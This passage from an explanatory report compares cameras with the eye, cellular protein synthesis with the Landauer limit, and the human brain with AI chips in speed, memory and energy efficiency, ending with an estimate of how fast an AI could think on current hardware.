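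Skorka and Joseph instead scored each camera by its weakest measure. The shortfalls ranged from 1.6 to 4.5 orders of magnitude. The weakest measure was usually the dimmest light a camera could use or its dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and faintest light it can record at once.

The eye doesn't reach its best on every measure at once, so multiplying the measures overstates its performance. Vision is sharpest at the centre of the retina, where there are none of the rods that work in the dimmest light. Elsewhere the rods pool their signals, which loses detail. The eye also follows rapid flicker best in bright light. Christiano raised similar objections himself.

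The measures also overlap. Electronic noise reduces a camera's dynamic range and prevents it from seeing in dim light, so multiplying the measures together can count the same fault twice. The more measures a comparison includes, the larger the total shortfall can be.

A camera's pixel count, frame rate and power can sensibly be combined into one figure, the energy it uses per light measurement. Multiplying pixels by images per second gives the number of measurements per second, and dividing power by that number gives the energy for each. *A 90 µW at 1 fps and 1.33 mW at 30 fps* (Rüedi, Quaglia and Graf, 2024) describes a sensor with 640 × 480 pixels that uses 1.33 milliwatts at 30 images per second, or about 144 picojoules per measurement.

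The eye's figure needs more assumptions. A retina weighs about 0.3 grams, and if it uses as much energy per gram as the brain does on average, it needs about 5 milliwatts. In bright light the eye can follow flicker at up to about 60 times a second. The result also depends on what we count as a pixel.

| Counted as a pixel | Number in one eye | Energy per measurement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rods and cones | 100 million | 0.8 picojoules | 0.006 |
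| Cones only | 5 million | 17 picojoules | 0.1 |
| Optic-nerve fibres | 1 million | 83 picojoules | 0.6 |

Counting only cones gives the fairest comparison in daylight, when the rods are saturated. On that basis, the camera uses about nine times as much energy as the eye. The camera's figure excludes image processing, while the retina's 5 milliwatts includes a good deal of processing done before the signal leaves the eye.

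Rüedi and colleagues' sensor is rather noisy, and a sensor that matches the eye in dim light needs more energy. Canon's two-megapixel sensor has a tenth of the noise and uses 320 milliwatts at 60 images per second, according to its datasheet (Canon, 2021). That is about 2,700 picojoules per measurement, or 160 times the cones' figure. Based on its stated sensitivity, it should be able to detect a surface of about 0.005 candelas per square metre through a fast lens at that speed, or 0.0007 with a 0.2-second exposure. The 2011 comparison put the eye's limit at 0.001. The eye can see much dimmer things, but without colour or fine detail.

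Cameras have largely caught up with the eye on dynamic range. The 2011 comparison gave the eye 126 decibels, a ratio of two million to one. Rüedi and colleagues' sensor reaches 120 decibels, and OMNIVISION's *OV50X50 50-Megapixel Product Brief* (2026) gives close to 110 for a phone sensor. A prototype from Canon (2025) reaches 156, about 30 times the eye's ratio. In bright light, it estimates the number of photons from how long the first takes to arrive, so it doesn't have to count them all. The eye can cover a wider range than any of these figures if it has time to adapt, but cameras can also change their exposure.

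Skorka and Joseph had suggested that stacking layers of electronics, as the retina stacks layers of cells, would improve cameras. Rüedi and colleagues' sensor is built that way.

Today's cameras therefore use one or two orders of magnitude more energy per measurement than the eye, depending on how dark it is, and have about the same dynamic range. Christiano's estimate of three orders of magnitude is too pessimistic for current sensors.

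His separate estimate for manufacturing, which favours the eye by six orders of magnitude, also needs adjusting. He equated the $15 price of a phone camera with 600 kilowatt-hours of energy, but at his price of $0.05 per kilowatt-hour it should be 300. He also assumed that phone cameras had a tenth as many pixels as the eye, but 50-megapixel sensors have about half as many. These two corrections reduce the difference to about five orders of magnitude. The true difference is probably smaller, because price overstates the energy used to make cameras, as it did for solar panels.

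Cameras are well ahead of eyes in peak performance. The camera at the Rubin Observatory in Chile has 3.2 billion pixels, and some high-speed cameras take more than a million images per second.

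## The energy cost of information processing in cells

Cells process information when they copy DNA and build proteins. Physics sets a minimum for the energy this takes, and cells come fairly close to it. A cell uses about 26 times the minimum to add one amino acid to a protein, while a logic gate in a modern chip uses at least 35,000 times the minimum to switch. But the gate is millions of times faster, and building a protein is a much simpler task than thinking.

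### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Any memory stores its bits in something physical. Imagine a box that contains a single gas molecule and has a partition down the middle. If the molecule is on the left, the bit is 0, and if it is on the right, the bit is 1. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whichever value it had before. One way is to take out the partition and push the molecule into the left half with a piston. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, so pushing takes work, and that energy ends up in the surroundings as heat. Pushing very slowly takes the least work:

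E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly the energy of a molecule's random motion, so E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Erasing a bit releases the same minimum heat in every other kind of memory. Erasure turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which requires at least kT ln 2 of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer published this result in 1961. Experiments have since reached the limit, but only with very slow erasure, according to *Thermodynamic Unification of Optimal Transport* (2022).

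*The Thermodynamics of Computation* (Bennett, 1982) explains that a step of a computation has to release this much heat only if it discards information, and that other steps have no minimum. The mathematician John von Neumann had wrongly assumed in 1949 that the minimum applied to every elementary step. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so we can always work out its input from its output. An AND gate discards information because it gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, and we can't tell from a 0 which of the three it received.

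Bennett (1973) showed in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* that a computer can perform any computation without discarding information. It records every step, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards, which clears the record reversibly. In principle, such a machine could use far less than kT of energy per step.

Practical reversible computers are at an early stage. The startup Vaire Computing has tested a chip called Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip on the same computations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. The chip combines reversible logic with a power supply that changes the voltage gradually and recovers some of the energy. The gradual changes make this approach slow.

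### The energy used to build a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. A molecular machine called the ribosome builds the chain by reading messenger RNA (mRNA), a working copy of a gene. Small carrier molecules called transfer RNAs (tRNAs) bring the amino acids. At each step, the ribosome has to add the right one of the 20:

- Information: log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits
- Landauer limit: 4.3 × kT ln 2 = 3.0 kT
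- Energy used: 4 phosphate bonds × 19 kT = 77 kT
- Energy used ÷ limit = 26

The cell breaks two high-energy phosphate bonds to attach an amino acid to its tRNA, and two more at the ribosome. The figure of 19 kT per bond corresponds to 47.7 kilojoules per mole released by splitting ATP. At the standard-conditions value of 30.5 kilojoules per mole, the ratio would be about 16.

These figures come from Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), who made the calculation for a whole protein in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*. They used a more general form of Landauer's result:

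minimum work = kT × (S₀ − S₁)

S₀ and S₁ measure the uncertainty about the system's state before and after the process. Kempes and colleagues imagined a large pool in which all 20 amino acids are equally common. An average protein in their calculation has 325 amino acids, so there are 20³²⁵ possible sequences, of which the ribosome makes one. Making that sequence takes at least 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules of work, and the cell uses 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

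The ratio depends on which steps we count as part of the computation. If we treat attaching amino acids to tRNAs as preparation, the ratio falls to 13. If we include the energy used to make the mRNA, it rises to between 45 and 64, but only for an mRNA that the cell uses once. Cells usually make many proteins from each mRNA, so the real increase is smaller. Other assumptions about the pool of amino acids can raise the minimum by a factor of 1.6.

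Some cells also use more energy per useful amino acid than their ribosomes use to add one. The smallest bacteria use over ten times as much as the largest, because so much of their protein production goes to replacing damaged proteins. The largest bacteria, yeast and mammalian cells are all close to the ribosome's figure.

Copying genetic material takes a similar amount of energy. Bennett estimated that cells use 20 to 100 kT for each nucleotide or amino acid they add. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, uses about 20 kT. Choosing one of four nucleotides takes two bits, for which the limit is 1.4 kT, so the enzyme uses about 14 times the minimum. In a preprint of their paper, Kempes and colleagues put DNA replication in bacteria at 165 times the minimum. They assumed 12 ATP per nucleotide, which presumably covers more than joining the nucleotides, since joining each one takes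 only two phosphate bonds.

### Comparison with computers

The table compares these processes with electronic ones. The limit for each is the number of bits multiplied by kT ln 2.

| Process | Energy used | Bits | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA polymerase adds a nucleotide | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 2 | 14 |
| Ribosome adds an amino acid | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 4.3 | 26 |
| Bacterium copies a nucleotide of DNA | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ J | 2 | 165 |
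| Logic gate switches | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ J | 1 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| Chip does a 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ J | about 16 | 3 million |
| Supercomputer (2017) does a bit operation | 5.3 × 10⁻¹³ J | 1 | 180 million |

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the figures for the gate and the arithmetic operation. The arithmetic operation combines two 16-bit numbers into one, so it discards about 16 bits. Kempes and colleagues used the supercomputer figure. They concluded that computers were about six orders of magnitude less efficient than ribosomes when each is compared with its own limit, but their figures give a ratio of seven million, which is closer to seven orders.

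That comparison puts the computer at a disadvantage because a supercomputer uses much of its energy to move data. According to Ho and colleagues, sending one bit across a chip takes about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, and fetching one from main memory takes about eight times as much. The ribosome doesn't use energy this way because the random motion of molecules brings the amino acids to it. Comparing the ribosome with a single gate is fairer, and reduces the ribosome's advantage to between three and six orders of magnitude.

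Engineers have built devices far more efficient than ordinary gates, but these work only at very low temperatures. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, describe a memory that stores a bit in the position of a tiny whirlpool of electric current. Amir (2026) reports in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that it uses an estimated five times the Landauer limit at −269 °C. The limit is about 70 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator would cancel this advantage, because it would release about 70 joules into the room for every joule of heat it removed from the device.

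The total would therefore be at least five times the room-temperature limit. The best large helium refrigerators use three or four times as much energy as an ideal one, and small laboratory coolers can use a hundred times as much. With these refrigerators, the memory would use roughly 15 to 500 times the limit, a range that includes the ribosome's energy use. Superconducting logic is similar. Johnson (2026) gives about 10⁻²¹ joules per operation at 4 kelvin for one type, or 26 times the room-temperature limit with an ideal refrigerator and more with a real one.

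### How energy, speed and errors trade off

A ribosome in a fast-growing bacterium adds perhaps 20 amino acids a second, or about 86 bits. A transistor switches in about 100 picoseconds, and an H100 chip runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. A gate can therefore work about 20 million times as fast as a ribosome, though it uses over a thousand times as much energy per bit. A bacterium can partly make up for the ribosome's slower speed by containing tens of thousands of ribosomes.

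Speed and energy use are connected. RNA polymerase can run in either direction, because random motion sometimes makes it remove the nucleotide it has just added. The energy it loses at each step, ε, determines how often it moves forwards:

forward steps ÷ backward steps = e^(ε/kT)

In Bennett's example, nucleotides are only 10% more concentrated than they would be at equilibrium. The enzyme then takes 11 steps forward for every 10 back and loses about 0.1 kT per step. This can be below the 1.4 kT limit because that limit applies to erasing information, and nothing has been erased while the DNA is still there to undo the copy. But progress is extremely slow. At the usual loss of 20 kT per step, the enzyme almost never steps back, and it adds about 30 nucleotides a second.

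Running slowly also causes errors. An enzyme that moves back and forth takes many steps for each step of net progress, and it can make a mistake at any of them. Bennett estimated that an enzyme with a basic error rate of 1 in 10,000 would make about 1 error in 1,000 if it dissipated 0.1 kT per step. At 0.0001 kT per step, almost all of its output would be wrong.

Ribosomes must also reject wrong tRNAs that often fit almost as well as the right one. The difference may be only one or two hydrogen bonds, worth a few kT. *Many Will Enter, Few Will Win* (2025) estimates that the ribosome would make errors more than 5% of the time if it relied on this difference alone. At 5%, only one in five million proteins of 300 amino acids would be free of errors. For half of them to be free of errors, the error rate would have to be about 0.2%.

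Cells solve this with **kinetic proofreading**, which checks the same fit twice. A tRNA first has to bind to the ribosome. The cell then splits a molecule of GTP, which carries about as much energy as ATP, and the tRNA has a second chance to fall off before the ribosome uses its amino acid. If each check lets through 1 in 20 wrong tRNAs, the two together let through 1 in 400. Splitting GTP makes the first step practically irreversible, so a wrong tRNA can't easily get in by skipping the first check.

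This GTP supplies one of the four phosphate bonds in the calculation for proteins, so accuracy accounts for about a quarter of the energy, plus whatever the cell uses on tRNAs it then rejects. In theory, accuracy should require much less energy. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) gives a formula for the minimum energy of copying at a given error rate. By that formula, reducing errors from 5% to 0.1% adds only about a third of kT per amino acid, compared with 19 kT for the GTP.

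DNA replication uses a different kind of proofreading. An enzyme cuts out nucleotides that don't match, but sometimes removes correct ones too. The cell then uses more energy to replace them.

Evolution seems to have favoured speed over both energy efficiency and accuracy in these machines. *Many Will Enter, Few Will Win* reports that ribosomes work at close to their best possible speed but make about ten times as many errors as a result. *Kinetic Proofreading and the Limits of Thermodynamic Uncertainty* (2019) cites evidence that ribosomes and a viral DNA-copying enzyme favour speed over saving energy. A ribosome that used much less than 77 kT might therefore be too slow or too inaccurate for a growing cell, in which case the room for useful improvement is less than a factor of 26.

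Electronic devices face the same trade-offs. According to *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020), erasing a bit in a limited time takes the Landauer limit plus extra energy inversely proportional to the time, so erasing it ten times as fast takes ten times as much extra energy.

Chips also have to be far more accurate than ribosomes. If a tenth of the 80 billion transistors in an H100 switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. The chance that random thermal motion pushes a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). Limiting such errors to one a year requires a barrier of about 60 kT.

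Even the most efficient gates in the table use about 24,000 kT, so the need for reliability explains only a small part of the difference. Bennett attributes most of the waste to size. Electronic components are huge compared with molecules, so switching them quickly takes a large pulse of energy. A chip could in principle recover that energy, but engineers find it easier to discard it, much as drivers use brakes instead of storing a car's energy in a flywheel.

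### Measuring the surroundings

Cells also have to sense their surroundings. *The Energetic Costs of Cellular Computation* (Mehta and Schwab, 2012) models a cell that measures the concentration of a chemical. A receptor on the cell switches on when the chemical binds to it. While it is on, it activates proteins inside the cell, and these gradually become inactive again. The number of active proteins therefore serves as a memory of recent concentrations, and the cell erases this memory as the proteins switch off.

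In the model, a cell that uses no energy learns nothing, because its proteins become active equally often whether the receptor is on or off. Learning more takes more energy. A cell that erases its memory slowly needs less power, but each measurement takes so much longer that the cell uses more energy in total. Mehta and Schwab suggest that this tradeoff could matter for dormant bacterial spores, which may add up faint signals for years before they start to grow.

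Mehta and Schwab didn't measure the energy that any cell uses, so their model doesn't show how efficient real cells are. In the experiments on swimming *E. coli* described earlier, the bacteria captured only about a hundredth of the useful information that physics allows. Those experiments measured information, not energy, but they are a reason not to assume that a cell does everything as well as it builds proteins.

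### Whether copying counts as computing

Although a ribosome only translates one sequence into another, Kempes and colleagues argue that this counts as computing because the process is reliable, repeatable and easy to describe as a digital operation. It is also more complex than erasing a bit, the standard example in this field, because the result depends on the input. This is a fair defence of the word "computation", but it leaves open whether we can learn anything about harder tasks from efficiency at such a simple one.

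Harder tasks don't necessarily use more energy per step. Bennett described a hypothetical chemical version of a Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation given enough rules and a long enough tape. The tape would be a molecule like RNA, and each rule would be an enzyme that changes one part of it. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (2025) analyses a very simple model of such a machine and finds that it could run at about 6.4 times the Landauer limit, with more than 20 correct results for each incorrect one.

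The paper takes this as a sign of how much evolution must have refined bacteria, which may replicate at less than ten times the minimum. But if a simple chemical system with no evolutionary history can get so close to the limit, as the model suggests, efficiency may be easy to achieve in anything that computes with single molecules. Each ATP molecule provides about 19 kT of energy, so any process that uses a few per step will be within a factor of about 100 of the limit. Kempes and colleagues likewise accept that most chemical processes that do the same job might be about as efficient.

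Brains can't take full advantage of this, because they have to send signals quickly over distances much larger than a molecule. Kempes and colleagues cite estimates that synapses, the connections between neurons, use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the Landauer limit. The ribosome's efficiency is therefore poor evidence that the brain is close to its own limit, even though evolution produced both.

We also don't know what the limit would be for thinking. The Landauer limit for a whole computation depends only on its input and output. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026), for example, calculates the minimum energy needed to fit a straight line to data without considering the steps in between. This approach works well for a ribosome, which does little except turn an input into an output of about the same length, but badly for a long chain of reasoning with a short answer.

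A person who spends an hour on a yes-or-no question produces one bit, while their 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules. That is about 10²⁵ times the Landauer limit for one bit, but nobody knows how to build a machine that could reason its way to the answer with close to that little energy.

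## The human brain and computer chips

Chips send signals about a million times as fast as the brain does, and their parts switch about a million times as often. The brain stores hundreds of times as much as a single chip and runs on 20 watts. It is less clear which does more computing per joule, because plausible estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000.

### Speed, memory and build cost

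The table compares the brain with Rubin, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2026. The data on the chip's memory comes from NVIDIA, and the data on its power comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. Most of the figures for the brain come from *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), an online essay that argues the brain is close to its physical limits.

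| Measure | Brain | Chip | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | up to 100 m/s | about 150 million m/s | about 1 million |
| Switching rate | up to 1,000 spikes a second | over a billion cycles a second | about 1 million |
| Memory | about 125 terabytes | 0.288 terabytes | 0.002 |
| Power (lower is better) | 20 watts | 2,300 watts | 0.009 |
| Weight of hardware that holds 125 terabytes | 1.4 kg | over 6,000 kg | below 0.0003 |

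We can estimate the brain's memory by treating the strength of each synapse as a stored number. At about 5 bits for each of 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the brain holds 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. About 430 Rubin chips, enough to fill six of NVIDIA's racks, can hold that much.

Brains also take far less energy to build than chips. Christiano estimated that the fat and protein in a brain contain about 2 kilowatt-hours. He put the manufacturing cost of a V100, an NVIDIA chip from 2017, at $3,000, and counted twenty of them as equal to one brain. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, $60,000 buys 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, nearly six orders of magnitude more than the brain contains. He thought the true difference was about five orders of magnitude.

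The size of the brain's advantage now depends on whether the chips have to match its computing speed or its memory. One Rubin chip does much more arithmetic per second than twenty V100s. At an assumed price of $50,000, it cuts the brain's advantage to between four and five orders of magnitude. But matching the brain's memory takes 430 of these chips, which raises the advantage to eight orders of magnitude. As with solar panels, the price of the chips overstates the energy used to make them. A brain also needs about 20 years of growth and learning, which use about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, whereas a company can quickly copy a trained AI onto new chips.

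### Estimating the brain's computing power

Estimates of the brain's computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second are inferences about how powerful a computer would have to be to do the same tasks, since the brain doesn't perform such operations itself. Carlsmith (2020) reviewed several ways of making this inference in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and consulted more than 30 experts.

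The most common method of estimating the brain's computing power counts signals. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through synapses. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and about one spike a second, which gives 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer can represent the effect of each signal with one FLOP, it needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. All of these numbers are uncertain, especially the number of FLOP per signal. Using this method, Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible.

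Another method scales up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate. Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations a second, and from that he estimated 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Energy use also sets an upper bound, because under the Landauer limit a brain using 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These are estimates of how much computing power is sufficient, and the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. Studying the steel bridge might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how few a clever builder could use. There is also no single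 number of bricks that is "equivalent" to the steel.

Simulating a brain in detail is a different task from matching its abilities. Carlsmith cites estimates by Sandberg and Bostrom that a simulation would need from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for a simple model of groups of neurons, to 10⁴³, for one that follows single molecules. Neuroscientists don't know how much of this detail matters. They have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations.

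### Energy per operation

At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 20 watts, the brain does the equivalent of 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Christiano compared this with the V100, which he said does 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second at 300 watts, or 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. On these figures, the brain is 300 times as efficient.

He then lowered his estimate to between one and two orders of magnitude. The V100 used 16-bit numbers, and he thought 8 bits were a better match for the brain. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but take less energy to multiply. He also allowed that the brain might do only 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and that the V100 moves more data per operation than it would need to.

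Chips have improved a good deal since then. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) put them at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves the brain ahead by a factor of 5. For 2026, NVIDIA gives the total computing power of a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips:

| Precision | FLOP per joule, whole data centre | Brain's advantage at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
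|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 4 |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10¹² | 7 |
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 31 |

These figures probably make the chips look better than they are. The data centre has 2,500 watts per chip, so if every chip draws its reported 2,300 watts, only 200 watts per chip remain for cooling, networking and everything else.

Much of the recent progress in chips' energy efficiency has come from using less precise numbers. Based on its reported power consumption, a Rubin chip does about 1.7 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, only 1.2 times as many as the H100, which NVIDIA launched in 2022.

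### The cost of moving data

A chip also uses energy to fetch the numbers it works on. Ho and colleagues' figure for main memory is about 5 picojoules per bit, so fetching one 8-bit connection strength takes about 40 picojoules. Multiplying it by an input and adding the result to a total takes only about 0.3 picojoules. A chip that used each connection strength only once per fetch would manage about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per joule, a thousandth of the brain's figure.

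Chips avoid most of this overhead by using each number many times. Rubin can do about 900 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so it reaches full speed only if it applies each connection strength to about 450 inputs at once, such as requests from hundreds of users. The brain doesn't need to do this, because each synapse both stores a connection strength and uses it.

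The brain is therefore about 7 times as efficient as a data centre that serves hundreds of users at once, but perhaps 1,000 times as efficient as one that runs a single brain-sized network for one purpose. Moving data is a practical problem for AI companies too. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* lists memory bandwidth and the links between chips among the main constraints on running AI agents.

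### How much more efficient chips could become

Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, estimated the energy-efficiency limit of present chip technology. They added up the least energy that transistors and wires could plausibly use, allowing for 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times as efficient as the H100 after adjusting for precision. This estimate leaves room for a 170-fold or 310-fold improvement over Rubin, depending on whether we compare 16-bit or 4-bit arithmetic.

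The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five either way. It mostly counts the short wires inside arithmetic units, so it is optimistic about moving data. But it also excludes several technologies that might do better, including reversible computers and chips that compute inside their memory, as the brain does.

Forethought calculated a much higher ceiling from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounded up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, 600,000 times the brain's 5 × 10¹³.

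The table repeats the calculation across Carlsmith's range. It converts Ho and colleagues' ceiling to 8-bit precision by dividing by four, because the energy multiplication needs grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

| Brain's FLOP per second | Rubin ÷ brain | Ceiling for present technology ÷ brain | Landauer limit ÷ brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 14 | 2,400 | 60 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.14 | 24 | 600,000 |
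| 10¹⁷ | 0.0014 | 0.24 | 6,000 |

Chips are already more efficient than brains if the lowest estimate is right, but present chip technology will probably never catch up if the highest is right.

The last column is the least reliable guide to what anyone could build. It assumes that a device erases each bit with the minimum energy, which requires working very slowly, and that moving data takes no energy. It also assumes ten erasures per operation, which is close to the fewest possible. An ordinary multiplier discards information at many of its gates, so a device would have to do most of its intermediate steps reversibly to erase only ten bits. A fully reversible computer could in principle go beyond this limit.

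### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit, which agrees with the middle row of the table. Cannell thinks the relevant limit is much closer, within about a factor of ten for a device of the brain's size.

The Landauer limit is about 0.02 electronvolts per bit at room temperature. Cannell argues that a reliable bit needs closer to 1 electronvolt, and that a wire loses about one bit's worth of energy for each nanometre a signal travels. By this rule, the brain's wiring alone needs 0.1–1 watt. Synapses also have to represent a range of strengths. Because the random motion of charged particles creates noise, 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them per signal, which adds another 0.1–1 watt. Cannell puts the brain's actual energy use at about 10 watts.

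He also defends the brain's slowness. On a fixed energy budget, a designer can choose a huge, slow memory or a small, fast one, and he argues that a learning system gains more from the huge one. If he is right, engineers will have used up most of the possible improvement in conventional hardware by the time they match the brain.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that these limits come from engineering rather than physics. Storing a bit reliably takes extra energy, but a device can in principle recover most of it when it erases the bit. Digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could take as little as 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analogue version. There is no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell answered that he had meant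 conventional computers, which don't recover energy, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

His rule about wires held up less well. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a contest, partly funded by Cannell, to find flaws in the essay. One entrant calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 1/200 of Cannell's minimum.

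The physicist Steven Byrnes, another winner, explained that the rule is wrong because the voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at almost the same moment, so the wire doesn't copy a bit from one nanometre to the next and has nothing to erase. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it. A thick cable shows that Cannell's minimum is not a law of physics, though it doesn't prove that the tiny wires on a chip could do as well.

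Some critics who commented on Cannell's essay questioned whether energy efficiency matters much. Cannell estimated that an AI with a brain-sized network would need about a kilowatt if it ran alongside many copies of itself. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, that power would cost less than $900 a year, far below a skilled worker's wages. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about a tenth as much as the chip.

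The brain may also be unable to use some of the best algorithms. People can recognise an object in 0.1 to 1 second, and neurons are so slow that this leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred sequential steps. Cannell takes this as a sign that the brain uses close to the fewest steps possible. One critic replied that a method with 1,000 sequential steps might need far fewer operations in total, but that evolution could not have used it because neurons are too slow.

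The critics are right about the physics. Cannell may still be roughly right about conventional chips, since they could become at most 24 times as efficient as the brain, according to the middle row of the table. This limits how efficiently chips can run but doesn't limit their peak performance.

### Limits on neurons

There is better evidence that neurons themselves have little room to improve. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) describes work by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin on ion channels, the tiny valves in a neuron's membrane that produce its spikes. Heat makes these channels open and close at random. Stiffer channels would be more reliable but would take more energy to open, so neurons use large numbers of unreliable ones, and a spike normally requires many of them to open together.

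Ion channels sometimes open by accident, which sets a minimum width for axons, the fibres that carry spikes to other neurons. A thinner axon has fewer channels, and Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that when an axon is only 150–200 nanometres wide, one channel opening by accident can set off a spike. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

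Signals have farther to travel in a larger brain. Wider axons carry them faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. Communication already accounts for 80% of the energy used by the human cortex. Primates have an advantage over rodents because most of their neurons stay small in species with larger brains. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a 45-kilogram brain.

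Food is another constraint. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later version of the article, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could support so many neurons only because they had learned to cook.

Laughlin expects diminishing returns from further investment in the brain, not a hard limit. Most of these limits on minds made of neurons don't apply to chips. For example, a spike travelling at 100 metres per second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. In that time, a signal at half the speed of light travels 225 kilometres, so a computer can be far larger than a brain without its signals taking longer to cross it.

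The biologist Gerhard Roth points out that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, but that their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory share the same basic arrangement. Such convergence often means that a design has little room left for improvement. However, all these circuits are made of slow, noisy neurons, so the shared arrangement may be the best design for thinking only when neurons are the building material.

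### Thinking 10,000 times faster

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that hardware from 2025 already permits human-style thought at 10,000 times human speed. Their calculation is simple:

- Transistor: at least 10⁹ switches a second
- Neuron: at most 100 spikes a second
- Ratio: 10⁷
- With 1,000 switches in sequence for each spike: 10⁷ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁴

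The allowance of 1,000 covers a spike whose strength changes 1,000 times along its route, with each change depending on the one before. It doesn't cover the neuron's "decision" to fire, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that took well over 1,000 steps in sequence.

The other inputs can also be adjusted. Some neurons can fire 1,000 times a second, and using that rate would reduce the answer to 1,000. But Ho and colleagues give a switching time of about 100 picoseconds, or 10¹⁰ switches a second, which would raise it back to 10,000. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how fast a chain of steps could run.

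The calculation leaves out memory, though. Suppose a 125-terabyte network could do everything a brain does, using 100 steps for each second of human thought. Running it 10,000 times as fast as a brain would take 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. About 570 Rubin chips could supply that at 8-bit precision, and about 430 could store the network.

Reading the connections from memory is much harder, because those 430 chips can read through their whole memory only 67 times a second. If each step uses every connection, the network runs at about two-thirds of the brain's speed. If the chips instead read only the connections of neurons that have just fired, and neurons fire once a second on average, the network could run up to 67 times as fast as the brain.

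Engineers can split one network across more chips so that each has less to read. Cannell's claim that adding chips would produce more copies of such a mind but not a faster one is therefore too strong. On the more favourable assumption, about 65,000 chips could read the connections fast enough for a 10,000-fold speed-up. But they would have to finish a step every microsecond, in which light travels only 300 metres. Coordinating so many chips at that pace is probably beyond present networks.

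Smaller networks are easier to speed up. NVIDIA's performance tests include AI models with one or two trillion parameters (adjustable numbers, comparable to connection strengths). At 4 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 0.5 terabytes, and the 72 chips in one rack could read all of them 2,800 times a second. How fast an AI could think on existing hardware therefore depends a good deal on whether it needs a network as large as the brain's.

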